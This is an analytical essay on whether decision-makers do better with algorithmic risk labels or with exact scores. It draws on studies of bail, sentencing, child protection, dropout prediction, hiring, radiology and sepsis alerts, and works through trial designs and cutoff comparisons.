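The results for the whole trial are similar. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the printout reduced release on a signature from 58% to 45% among people with a new-arrest score of 5. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. New arrests followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

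One of two tentative explanations from Danser and colleagues is that the assessment predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low failure-to-appear scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. This evidence has its own selection problem, because it covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If the judge recognised which high scorers were dependable and released them more often, the score would look less informative than it was.

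The other explanation is that bail rarely changes behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if released on cash bail. If the printout changed about 6% of decisions, and 5% of the people affected responded to bail, new arrests would change by at most about 0.3 percentage points, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect.

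If bail does little to prevent misbehaviour, that can explain why arrests didn't fall, but not why accuracy didn't rise. Ben-Michael and colleagues count bail as the correct decision for anyone who would have misbehaved if released on a signature, even if that person would also have misbehaved on bail. A judge could therefore be perfectly accurate by this measure and still have almost no effect on crime.

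### Child protection in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a risk score at an agency that responds to reports of child abuse and neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate, and choose about 30% of them. The algorithm estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years, mainly from the household's earlier contact with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, which the team heard before looking at the score.

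The screen showed each child's risk as a score from 1 to 20, with the highest score in the household displayed most prominently. The corner of the screen also showed the probability, which was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. Workers seem to have discussed only the score. The tool made no recommendation, and managers encouraged but didn't require workers to use it.

Over 17 months, the trial randomly assigned which households' scores the teams could see, and households that were reported again kept their assignment. The analysis covers 4,681 children. To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records that neither the workers nor the algorithm had. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or drug exposure, into an index measured in standard deviations.

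| Measure | Without score | Change with score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index, all children | 0 | −0.050 (0.025) |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (0.019) |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (0.3) |
| Harm index, children not investigated | 0.001 | −0.060 (0.033) |
| Investigated children found to have an injury | 6.0% | +5.1 points (2.1) |

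The fall in injury admissions is 21%, with a 95% interval from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. In an earlier version of their paper, Grimon and Mills estimated a 29% fall. They chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the worst-1% measure or the index that combines the six kinds. The evidence of a benefit is therefore encouraging but not strong.

### How the workers used the number

With the tool, the teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they left alone later had fewer hospital visits related to harm, and investigators found injuries more often in the children they visited. Investigation rates hardly varied with the score in either group, and the total number of investigations didn't rise.

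To understand why harm fell, Grimon and Mills examined the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. When teams had the score, their notes mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 points more often (p = 0.059) and used words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", 4.3 points more often (p = 0.039). The reduction in harm was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. These patterns suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left the team more time to consider what the new report added.

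Random assignment gave both groups the same average risk, so if the 70% of children whom the teams didn't investigate were 0.06 standard deviations safer, the other 30% must have started out about 0.14 standard deviations more at risk. Yet they ended up no worse than the investigated children in the control group. Investigations would therefore have had to prevent all of that extra harm, which is a lot to expect from a home visit and the services that follow. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true shift may have been smaller.

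The score may also have mattered less than the reminder to think about family history. Technical problems hid the score for 11% of the children assigned to have one, and their outcomes resembled the control group's. That is consistent with the score itself mattering, but this group of about 250 children is too small to show it. Grimon and Mills say they can't rule out a general reminder effect, and they leave the effect of presentation to future research.

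They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers with the score did about as well as this rule or slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In a newer trial, officials responded more directly to a score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw the score alongside the usual records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later maltreatment referrals fell. A numerical score can therefore lead officials either to follow its ranking or to decide on other grounds.

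### Whether compression could explain the results

Coarsening probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement in Dane County. The judge saw six-level scores as well as the yes-or-no recommendation, and six levels can preserve almost all of a score's value when outcomes are noisy. If the scores barely separated people who missed court from people who didn't, an exact probability would have added little. The violence flag hides detail, but we can't tell from the trial what the judge would have done with that detail.

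The recommendation may have affected the decisions more than the coarsening did. Greiner and colleagues found in the first year's data that bail types and amounts varied less when the judge had the printout. The judge may have become more consistent, or the advice may have displaced useful information about individual defendants. Since the printout always included both scores and a recommendation, the trial can't separate their effects.

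The judge set bail in a quarter of cases, while the formula advised it in more than a third. The judge may have considered needless bail worse than the county's formula implied, or may have known reassuring facts about many defendants. Either would explain the leniency, so knowing how often the judge disagreed with the formula isn't enough to tell whether the judge applied a different threshold or had information the formula lacked.

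The judge may also have known most of what the printout contained. The Colorado tool was useful even though workers could already look up nearly everything that went into its score. It may have saved them work by summarising a long family history. The assessment given to the judge uses only nine factors, so there is less to summarise.

The Colorado result isn't evidence for exact probabilities either, because workers discussed the coarser score even though the probability was on the screen. The score's twenty levels lose little detail for most children, though the top level probably covers a wide range of risks, since the probability rises from 14% to 48% between scores of 15 and 20. A "high risk" label might have prompted the same discussion of family history, but it might also have led teams to investigate everyone who received it.

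Showing a score without a recommendation may not explain Colorado's success, because the trials also differed in whether a team or one judge decided, whether the algorithm used information about the current case, and how much the cautious action could achieve. Court officials can respond strongly to a risk tool, at least when it comes with other help. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite an older bail trial in which a simple risk tool and telephone reminders raised release without bail from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates.

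### A trial that would compare formats

A decisive trial would use one algorithm and randomly show its output as a probability, a yes-or-no label or one of three categories. None of the displays would recommend an action. Each label and category would state the average risk of the cases it covers, so that vague wording couldn't explain any difference between the formats. A fourth group would see no output, to test whether any of the formats was better than none.

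Judges who saw all three formats in quick succession could use what they learned from the probabilities to interpret the labels. Giving each judge a single format would avoid this but require many judges, because some are much harsher than others. As a compromise, a trial could have each judge use the formats in random order, each for several months, and exclude the first weeks after each switch from the analysis.

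In a random subset of cases, judges would state their own estimate of the risk before seeing the output. They would also say how bad they consider each error. This information would help to separate the explanations:

- If coarsening does the damage, the probability should beat the label most clearly where judges have useful private information or a threshold far from the cutoff.
- If the predictions are weak, no format should help, and even a statistical model that combines the score with the judges' own estimates should predict little better than those estimates alone.
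- If judges already know what the algorithm knows, the score should predict well by itself but add little to their estimates.
- If they disagree with the designers about costs, they should reject the label mainly when the stated risk lies between their threshold and the cutoff.

The method for missing outcomes works for these comparisons too, but it increases the number of cases needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

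15.7 × variance / difference²

The variance is about 0.21 if 70% of decisions are right and the researchers can see whether each one was. Missing outcomes raise it to about 0.6 at Dane County's rates of bail and new arrests.

| Difference in accuracy to detect | Laboratory result it comes from | Cases per format, all outcomes known | Cases per format, outcomes missing after bail |
|---|---|---|---|
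| 8 points | Loan label against probability, middling scores | 500 | 1,500 |
| 2.9 points | Loan label against probability, all scores | 3,900 | 11,000 |
| 0.2 points | Three categories against probability in fact-checking | 820,000 | 2.4 million |

Adjusting for three comparisons between formats increases the number of cases needed by about a third. Detecting the 2.9-point difference would then take about 45,000 cases across the three formats. Dane County had 2,262 arrests in the trial's first year, so at that rate it would need 20 years to reach this number. Twenty such counties could reach it in one year, plus follow-up. Including the no-output group and accounting for differences between judges would increase the total further.

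The effect in practice could easily be smaller than in the laboratory. Changing the format can't matter much if judges act on the output as rarely as the Dane County judge did. If the effect were half as large, the trial would need four times as many cases to detect it.

A trial that enrolled only cases with scores near the cutoff would need fewer cases. To detect an 8-point difference, a trial of the three formats would need about 6,000 such cases after the same adjustment. If a third of arrests qualified, eight counties of Dane's size could supply them in a year. The 8-point difference comes from one part of a small experiment and may be exaggerated, so researchers should plan to enroll more cases.

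A child protection trial would be harder still. If the choice of format had half the effect of providing the score, the difference would be 0.025 standard deviations of the harm index. Detecting it would take about 25,000 children per format, before allowing for siblings who share a household. At the Colorado agency's pace, enrolling enough children for all three formats would take more than 20 years.

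## What happens in working systems where the label changes

A trial that randomly varied the format could take decades in one county, but working systems already provide evidence on a narrower question. A system that turns scores into labels gives different labels to some people whose scores are almost the same. Researchers can compare how officials treat those people to measure the label's effect without running an experiment.

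### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Suppose a court's tool labels everyone with a score of 10 or more "high risk", and judges release these shares of defendants:

| Score | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk | High risk | High risk | High risk |
| Released | 74% | 72% | 70% | 56% | 54% | 52% |

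The release rate falls by 2 percentage points with each step up in the score, probably because the files of higher scorers contain more unfavorable information. If that trend continued, 68% of the defendants who scored 10 would be released. Only 56% are, so the "high risk" label lowers their chance of release by 12 points. Comparing the average of the three "low risk" columns with the average of the three "high risk" columns gives a gap of 18 points, which mixes the label's effect with real differences in risk.

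The method works only if people just above the cutoff resemble people just below it in everything but the label. They won't if the official who fills in the form adjusts the answers to get someone across the cutoff. Researchers look for signs of this, such as an unusual number of people on one side or a sudden change in age or criminal record at the cutoff. The comparison also fails if something else changes at the same score, such as a legal rule. When scores are whole numbers, nobody scores between 9 and 10, so researchers have to assume that the trend would have continued smoothly across the gap. Even when these conditions hold, the result applies only to people near the cutoff.

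The meaning of a jump at the cutoff depends on whether the judge could also see the score. A judge who sees only "high risk" should treat a defendant who barely qualified like the average person with that label, so good reasoning would produce a jump. If the judge also sees the score, the label adds no information, and a jump must have another cause, such as fear of overruling advice.

### Labels that moved bail and sentencing decisions

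The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976. From March 2011 to mid-2013 it used a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Court officers described each case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level but didn't give the score. The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

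In June 2011 a new state law introduced a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The law left the points and risk levels unchanged. A judge could overrule the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk level. Albright reconstructed the points that judges never heard for about 131,000 cases.

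| Cutoff | Jump in release without money bail before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The recommendation was the same for low and moderate risk, so the jump between those levels mainly reflects the risk information judges received. The law hardly changed that jump, but it nearly doubled the one between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stopped.

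The risk level doesn't explain all of the earlier 6.5-point jump. About 40% of defendants just below the upper cutoff had a previous felony conviction, compared with about 60% just above it. Subtracting one period's jump from the other's removes the effect of this difference, because the difference was almost the same in both periods.

Albright also had to allow for calls in which the officer left out the risk level, which the law no longer permitted. The jump between low and moderate risk was about 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges used the level in about 80% of the earlier cases. Some of the 6.2-point difference could therefore come from more judges hearing "high risk". If hearing "high" instead of "moderate" lowers the chance of release without money bail by L percentage points, then

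effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

The earlier jump of 6.5 points limits L to 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Just above the cutoff, 16% of defendants were released without money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%. The calculation treats the estimated jumps as exact, although the earlier ones come from less than three months of data.

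The law also affected cases in which judges could have learned hardly anything from the risk level. Among people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no points, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant causes trouble, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's theory. The evidence fits, since the recommendation followed mechanically from a level that most judges already knew. But this recommendation had the authority of a law, so judges may instead have deferred to the legislature's view of how much risk was acceptable, or preferred not to have to give a reason.

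Albright cites one earlier result in the same direction, from Bo Cowgill's *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018). Cowgill compared defendants on either side of the cutoffs between risk categories in COMPAS, a commercial tool with hundreds of inputs, and found that the category affected criminal proceedings. Albright doesn't say whether the judges also saw the COMPAS score. If they did, the result is better evidence that labels have an effect beyond the information they carry.

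Judges in Virginia received both a label and a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that the state's courts adopted in 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state sentencing commission set the cutoff to identify the lowest-risk quarter. For people below it, the cover page had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which meant probation or, for those facing prison, possibly a shorter jail term. The score appeared further back in the papers as a number of points, with no reoffending rate beside it.

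Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Stevenson and Doleac found no sudden change at the cutoff in age, race, gender, recent convictions or recommended sentence, so there is no sign that officials adjusted the scores. A separate tool for sexual offences raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50% once a person's score passed the first cutoff. People just past that cutoff were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 34% longer.

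The Virginia judges may never have turned to the page with the score. Colorado's child protection teams seem to have ignored a probability in the corner of their screen, so a number that people have to look for may have little more effect than a hidden one. The tick also brought alternative punishment within Virginia's guidelines, and judges there must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. Part of the jump could therefore come from judges avoiding paperwork.

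### Labels that judges overruled

Judges in these states also rejected many of the recommendations. In Virginia, they diverted only 44% of the people whom the tool recommended for alternative punishment. In Kentucky, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation. It would have risen by 37 points instead of 4 if judges had always followed the recommendation.

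The 4-point rise can be consistent with Albright's estimate that release without money bail rose by 15 points among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Many defendants who get money bail pay it and go home, so releasing them without it doesn't change whether they spend the next months in jail.

A label can change many decisions at its cutoff even when people reject its recommendation most of the time. Before the Kentucky law, about 18% of defendants with 13 points were released without money bail. The law raised this share by about 10 percentage points, so judges still rejected the recommendation in roughly 72% of these cases. Such a label will look weak in studies that count how often people follow advice, but strong in studies that measure the jump in decisions at the cutoff.

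The Kentucky judges probably resisted because of the cutoff more than the format. The legislature recommended release without money bail for scores below 14, the low and moderate levels, which covered about 90% of cases. Judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail, which would have matched a cutoff of 4. The legislature evidently considered needless bail a more serious mistake than the judges did, and showing judges a more precise risk estimate would not have settled that disagreement.

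Virginia judges had another reason to disagree with the risk score, which counted youth against defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only 9. Judges often spared young defendants prison anyway, in keeping with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency. Sentencing is partly about blame, so a judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still reject prison.

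Judges also responded when the box was left unticked. The tool for nonviolent offences could only recommend leniency, but total incarceration for these offences didn't fall, so if people with a tick were getting shorter sentences, people without one must have been getting longer ones. The tool for sexual offences could only recommend more severity, yet average sentences for rape fell by roughly a quarter after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that an unticked box gave judges a way to justify leniency if the person reoffended. Some users are likely to treat an unticked box as advice even if the designer intends it to mean "no recommendation".

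Among nonviolent offenders, new felony convictions within three years rose by about 1 percentage point after the tool was introduced, and judges seemed to use it less over time. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

### Labels that nobody had to act on

Unlike judges, who have to decide every case, schools can choose not to act on a warning about a pupil. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted whether middle school pupils would finish high school on time. Schools could see each pupil's predicted probability of graduating, but the main output was a label of low, moderate or high risk. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes lists with green, yellow or red beside each pupil's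 name.

According to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), the system chose each pupil's colour by comparing the predicted probability with a cutoff of 78.5%, allowing a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for most pupils. It labelled pupils below about 75.5% high risk and those above about 81.5% low risk. It labelled the pupils in between "moderate", shown in yellow, because their predictions were too uncertain to place them on either side of the cutoff. A school counsellor could easily take yellow to mean a medium level of risk instead.

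If a high-risk label brings useful help, pupils who narrowly qualify for one should graduate more often than nearly identical pupils who narrowly miss it. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that labeling pupils high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised their graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). They estimated that labeling pupils moderate-risk rather than low-risk raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

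These results are compatible with both no effect and a large one. A gain of 5 points would equal the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The widths of these intervals imply that the study would have needed nearly four times as many pupils near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

Nobody can tell from the data whether schools ignored the label or gave help that didn't work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the predictions and kept no systematic record of what they did. About two-thirds of schools regularly logged on to the system, but an analysis restricted to active users showed no clear effect either.

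Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have targeted help just as well using information about schools and districts instead of individual predictions, since a tenth of the state's dropouts came from only five schools. If they are right, replacing the labels with scores would have made little difference.

### What hiring managers achieved by overruling colours

Ignoring a label is sensible if the person has useful information that the algorithm lacks. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) examined whether managers had such information at 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants took an online test, and managers received the result as green, yellow or red, apparently with no finer score. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred.

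The test contained useful information. New workers stayed about 25% longer after firms introduced it. This mattered because firms paid to train new hires, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible, so that managers with few green applicants would not look more independent. The average rate was 22%. At the same location and with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who left about 6% sooner.

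The firms' records don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be green applicants who turned the job down. But the result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Of these, green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Green applicants stayed only about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

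In the firms that measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive workers, which suggests they weren't accepting less loyal workers to get faster ones. Managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to discover their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

Bail judges may do no better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm, so a bank or court that banned overruling would also lose the cases where it improves decisions.

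The colours may have made bad exceptions harder to avoid. A yellow applicant just below the green cutoff is almost as promising as a green one just above it, so choosing the yellow one after a good interview carries little risk. The risk is much greater when a manager chooses a yellow applicant who was nearly red over the best green one. Managers who see only colours can't tell these exceptions apart. With scores, they could limit exceptions to close calls, but nobody knows whether they would have done so, because Hoffman and colleagues had no group of managers who saw scores.

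### Why a jump doesn't favour the score

A jump in decisions at a cutoff shows that the label affects them, but people might still decide worse with the score alone. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's study, loan specialists made better decisions with the label cut at 50 than with the probability. A researcher who saw only the decisions made with that label would probably have found a jump at 50 and might have blamed the label for it.

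None of the working systems described here replaced a label with a score. Kentucky added a recommendation to a risk level, and the cutoff studies in Virginia and Wisconsin compare one label with another. An agency that shows labels could provide better evidence by switching its offices to scores one at a time, in random order, and comparing the offices that have switched with those that haven't yet.

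### Near-identical people, unequal treatment

Labels disadvantage people near the cutoff even when decisions are good on average. If a Virginia defendant just below the cutoff would get 12 months, a 23% longer sentence for a defendant just above it would be nearly 15 months. The two could differ by a single item on a worksheet.

Expected loss barely reflects this harm, because the two actions are almost equally good for anyone near the decision threshold. If the threshold is 30%, detaining a man whose risk is 29% instead of releasing him hardly changes the average loss. But the decision is very important to him, and if detained, he could fairly ask why a man with nearly the same record went home.

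Showing the score would reduce the jump, but it could make treatment depend more on which judge hears the case. Suppose judges' thresholds range evenly from 20% to 40%. If all of them obeyed a label with a 30% cutoff, none would detain a man with a 29% risk and all would detain one with a 31% risk. If they saw scores and applied their own thresholds, 45% would detain the first man and 55% the second. The gap between the two men's chances of detention would shrink from 100 percentage points to 10. But if two men with a 30% risk went before two randomly chosen judges, they would have an even chance of getting different decisions, whereas the label would have given them the same one.

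Judges don't all follow labels, so courts can have both problems at once. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges differ widely in how closely they follow risk tools, and that they follow them inconsistently for different types of defendant. A defendant just above a cutoff may be unlucky in the label, the judge or both.

A score has a clearer advantage when the decision can vary by degrees. A judge must either detain someone or not, but can increase the length of a sentence or the amount of supervision gradually with risk. Virginia's tool for sexual offences instead used steps, raising the top of the sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300% as people crossed successive cutoffs. Where officials want to keep a label, leaving out the recommendation may also help. In Kentucky, the recommendation accounted for up to half of the jump between moderate and high risk.

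Scores can also change sharply at a cutoff in one of their inputs. Virginia's tool added 13 points for being under 30, so two defendants with identical records could have very different scores if one was a month short of 30 and the other a month past it. Showing judges the total score would not have removed that difference.

In Wisconsin, the score would have distinguished between some pupils who got the same label. The predictions understated pupils' chances of graduating, and did so more for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, White pupils scored about 35% and other pupils about 60%. Both scores counted as "high risk", so the school's list would have shown both groups in red. A counsellor who worked through the list from the lowest score up would have reached the White pupils first.

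## Medical studies of marks, alerts and probability scores

A bail judge uses a risk label for one decision, but several people in a hospital may use the same score for different decisions. A nurse might use it to decide whether to check on a patient again, and a doctor to decide whether to start a drug. The harm done by a false alarm or a missed case differs between these decisions. It also differs between patients, because an operation that is routine for one person could kill another.

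Doctors can often run a further test, which changes the best cutoffs. Suppose missing an infection counts as a loss of 10 and treating needlessly as a loss of 1. If the doctor can only treat or wait, they should treat when the probability of infection is above 1/11, or about 9%. Now add a perfectly accurate test whose cost and discomfort count as a loss of 0.2. If the probability of infection is p, the expected loss is 10p from waiting, 1 − p from treating, and 0.2 from testing. The doctor should wait below 2%, test between 2% and 80%, and treat at once above 80%.

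A 9% cutoff for the label is now in the wrong place. Patients with risks of 5% and 50% get different labels, although both should have the test. Patients with risks of 50% and 90% get the same label, although only the patient at 50% should have it. At a hospital where the test means a long delay and counts as a loss of 0.8, doctors should test only patients with a risk between 8% and 20%, so the two hospitals could use the same score but would need different categories.

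### Marks on mammograms

Long before current AI, radiologists read mammograms with the help of computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious places in the image. Each mark was in effect a label for one spot. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which used mammograms taken in 1996, 64% of the cases had at least one mark. If the software marked the same share of women in ordinary screening, only about 1 in 100 of those marked would have cancer, even if it missed no cancers.

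In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) found that radiologists made fewer errors with the software's help but ignored more than two-thirds of its marks.

In another experiment from that period, nine screening radiologists and three residents each read 200 mammography cases twice, once with automatic marks and once with an interactive system that hid its marks and scores until the reader asked about a particular spot. The researchers measured the average share of cancers that readers located while raising false alarms on no more than 20% of the other cases. This share was 0.57 without help and 0.62 with the interactive system (p = 0.009), while automatic marks made no difference.

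The result favours a score on request over an unrequested label, but the experiment changed both the form of the advice and how readers got it. Readers may have benefited from the score, or from having to find a suspicious spot before they could get advice about it. About 40% of the cases contained a cancer, compared with less than 1% in real screening, so readers also had much more reason than usual to take the advice seriously.

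Radiologists seem to follow a label more over time when it is right more often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but 12% by the second year.

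The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Agreement rates can't separate these explanations. Patient mortality didn't change, but probably only a large change in diagnostic accuracy would affect it. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results while others accepted nearly all of them, so the same flag can lead to a different diagnosis depending on who reads the scan.

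### Radiologists who saw exact probabilities

Two of the researchers who ran the fact-checking experiment had already tested exact probabilities on professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to estimate the chance of various findings on chest X-rays. In the main part of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data. They read 15 in each of four conditions: with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

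The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's probabilities did not on average. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the same image, a mistake called correlation neglect.

An invented case shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and a faint shadow leads the radiologist to put the chance at 40% for this patient. The shadow has multiplied the odds by six, from 1 to 9 up to 2 to 3. The AI also shows 40%, based on the same shadow. It adds no new evidence, so the right answer is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as new evidence multiplies the odds by six again and reaches 80%. One who makes the same mistake but also gives the figure only half the weight appropriate for new evidence (on a logarithmic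 scale of odds) reaches 62%.

Here the under-response makes the other mistake less harmful. If the AI had noticed something separate from the shadow, 80% would have been right and 62% too low. A display that made radiologists follow the AI more closely, as the yes-or-no label did for loan specialists, would therefore help when the AI's evidence is separate from the radiologist's and do harm when it is the same. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless the mistakes can be corrected, hospitals should usually give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both together.

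Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed data from all 227 radiologists in the experiment's three designs. Martin counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 50% as the average estimate of five experts. The radiologists' estimates were right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it.

Measuring accuracy with a 50% cutoff may miss changes that matter to patients. If the AI lowers a radiologist's estimate of a dangerous finding from 40% to 3%, the patient might avoid an unnecessary scan. But both estimates are below 50%, so the change doesn't affect measured accuracy. The cutoff suits a doctor who considers a missed finding and a false alarm equally bad, which is unusual in medicine.

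Radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate or if their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. With the other factor held constant, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.7 points more, and those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained 0.5 points more.

The second association is less certain because it isn't statistically significant without the third design, in which radiologists got the AI's predictions on a second look at the same X-rays and might have improved even without them. If the association is real, percentages are most useful to people who know how reliable their own judgments are. The experiment can't show whether other people would do better with labels, because nobody received labels.

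### Why most alerts are false

An alert faces a harder problem than a second opinion on an X-ray, because it has to pick a few sick patients out of a large number who are mostly well. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 emergency patients have sepsis. A good algorithm scores them, and if we pick one patient with sepsis and one without, the first has the higher score 94% of the time. If the scores in each group follow normal curves of equal width (a d′ of about 2.2), different cutoffs give these results:

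| Sepsis cases above the cutoff | Missed cases | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 120 | 253 | 32% |
| 80% | 40 | 160 | 854 | 16% |
| 90% | 20 | 180 | 1,756 | 9% |
| 95% | 10 | 190 | 2,836 | 6% |

At the 80% cutoff, the algorithm wrongly flags fewer than 9% of the patients without sepsis. But 49 patients don't have sepsis for every one who does, so false alerts outnumber true ones by more than five to one.

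Each time the cutoff is lowered, finding another case adds more false alerts than before. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% finds 20 more cases and adds about 900 false alerts, or 45 for each extra case. That is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least 45 times as bad as a false alert. A hospital that looked only at the overall ratio at 90% sensitivity, about ten false alerts for each true one, would greatly underestimate how many false alerts each extra case adds.

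These figures hold only if staff respond to every alert. If they respond to 90% of alerts at the 80% cutoff, they treat 144 of the 200 cases in time. At the 90% cutoff, they need to respond to 80% of alerts to match that. If the extra false alerts make them respond less often than that, they will treat fewer cases in time at the more sensitive setting.

Plain alerts also look the same for patients with very different risks. At the 80% cutoff, a patient who barely triggers an alert has about a 3.5% chance of sepsis, while about 70 of the 1,014 alerts are for patients who are more likely than not to have it. A nurse with several alerts to answer would want to know which patients those are, and printing the score on each alert would show this without adding any alerts.

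### A sepsis alert with a third answer

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, tried another way to reduce false alarms. Their model, COMPOSER, compares each patient's data with its training data. If the two are too different, perhaps because someone entered a value wrongly or the patient is unusual, the model marks the case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. The developers report that this removes 75% of false alarms.

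COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label depends on whether a patient's data resemble its training data, whereas the neutral message that McLaughlin and Spiess proposed is most useful for cases close to the cutoff. If the data do resemble its training data, COMPOSER makes a prediction even when the patient's risk is close to the cutoff. Otherwise it may make none, even for a patient who looks desperately ill.

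*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a model at two emergency departments in San Diego. Each hour, the model estimated every patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. If the score passed a cutoff that catches 80% of cases, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert listing the main factors behind the score. Earlier work had found that about 20% of alerts at this cutoff were correct.

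The model could rate a patient as high risk, low risk or indeterminate, but only a high score triggered the alert, so nurses apparently couldn't distinguish "indeterminate" from "low risk". A nurse who takes the lack of an alert as reassurance could be misled about the patients whose risk the model couldn't classify as high or low.

Nurses saw few alerts, about 1.65 each per month. They dismissed only 6% without choosing a response and chose to notify a doctor immediately in about 55% of cases. If they passed on every true alert, about 36% of the warnings doctors received would have been correct, compared with 20% of the original alerts. The nurses may therefore have given doctors more reliable warnings than the algorithm alone.

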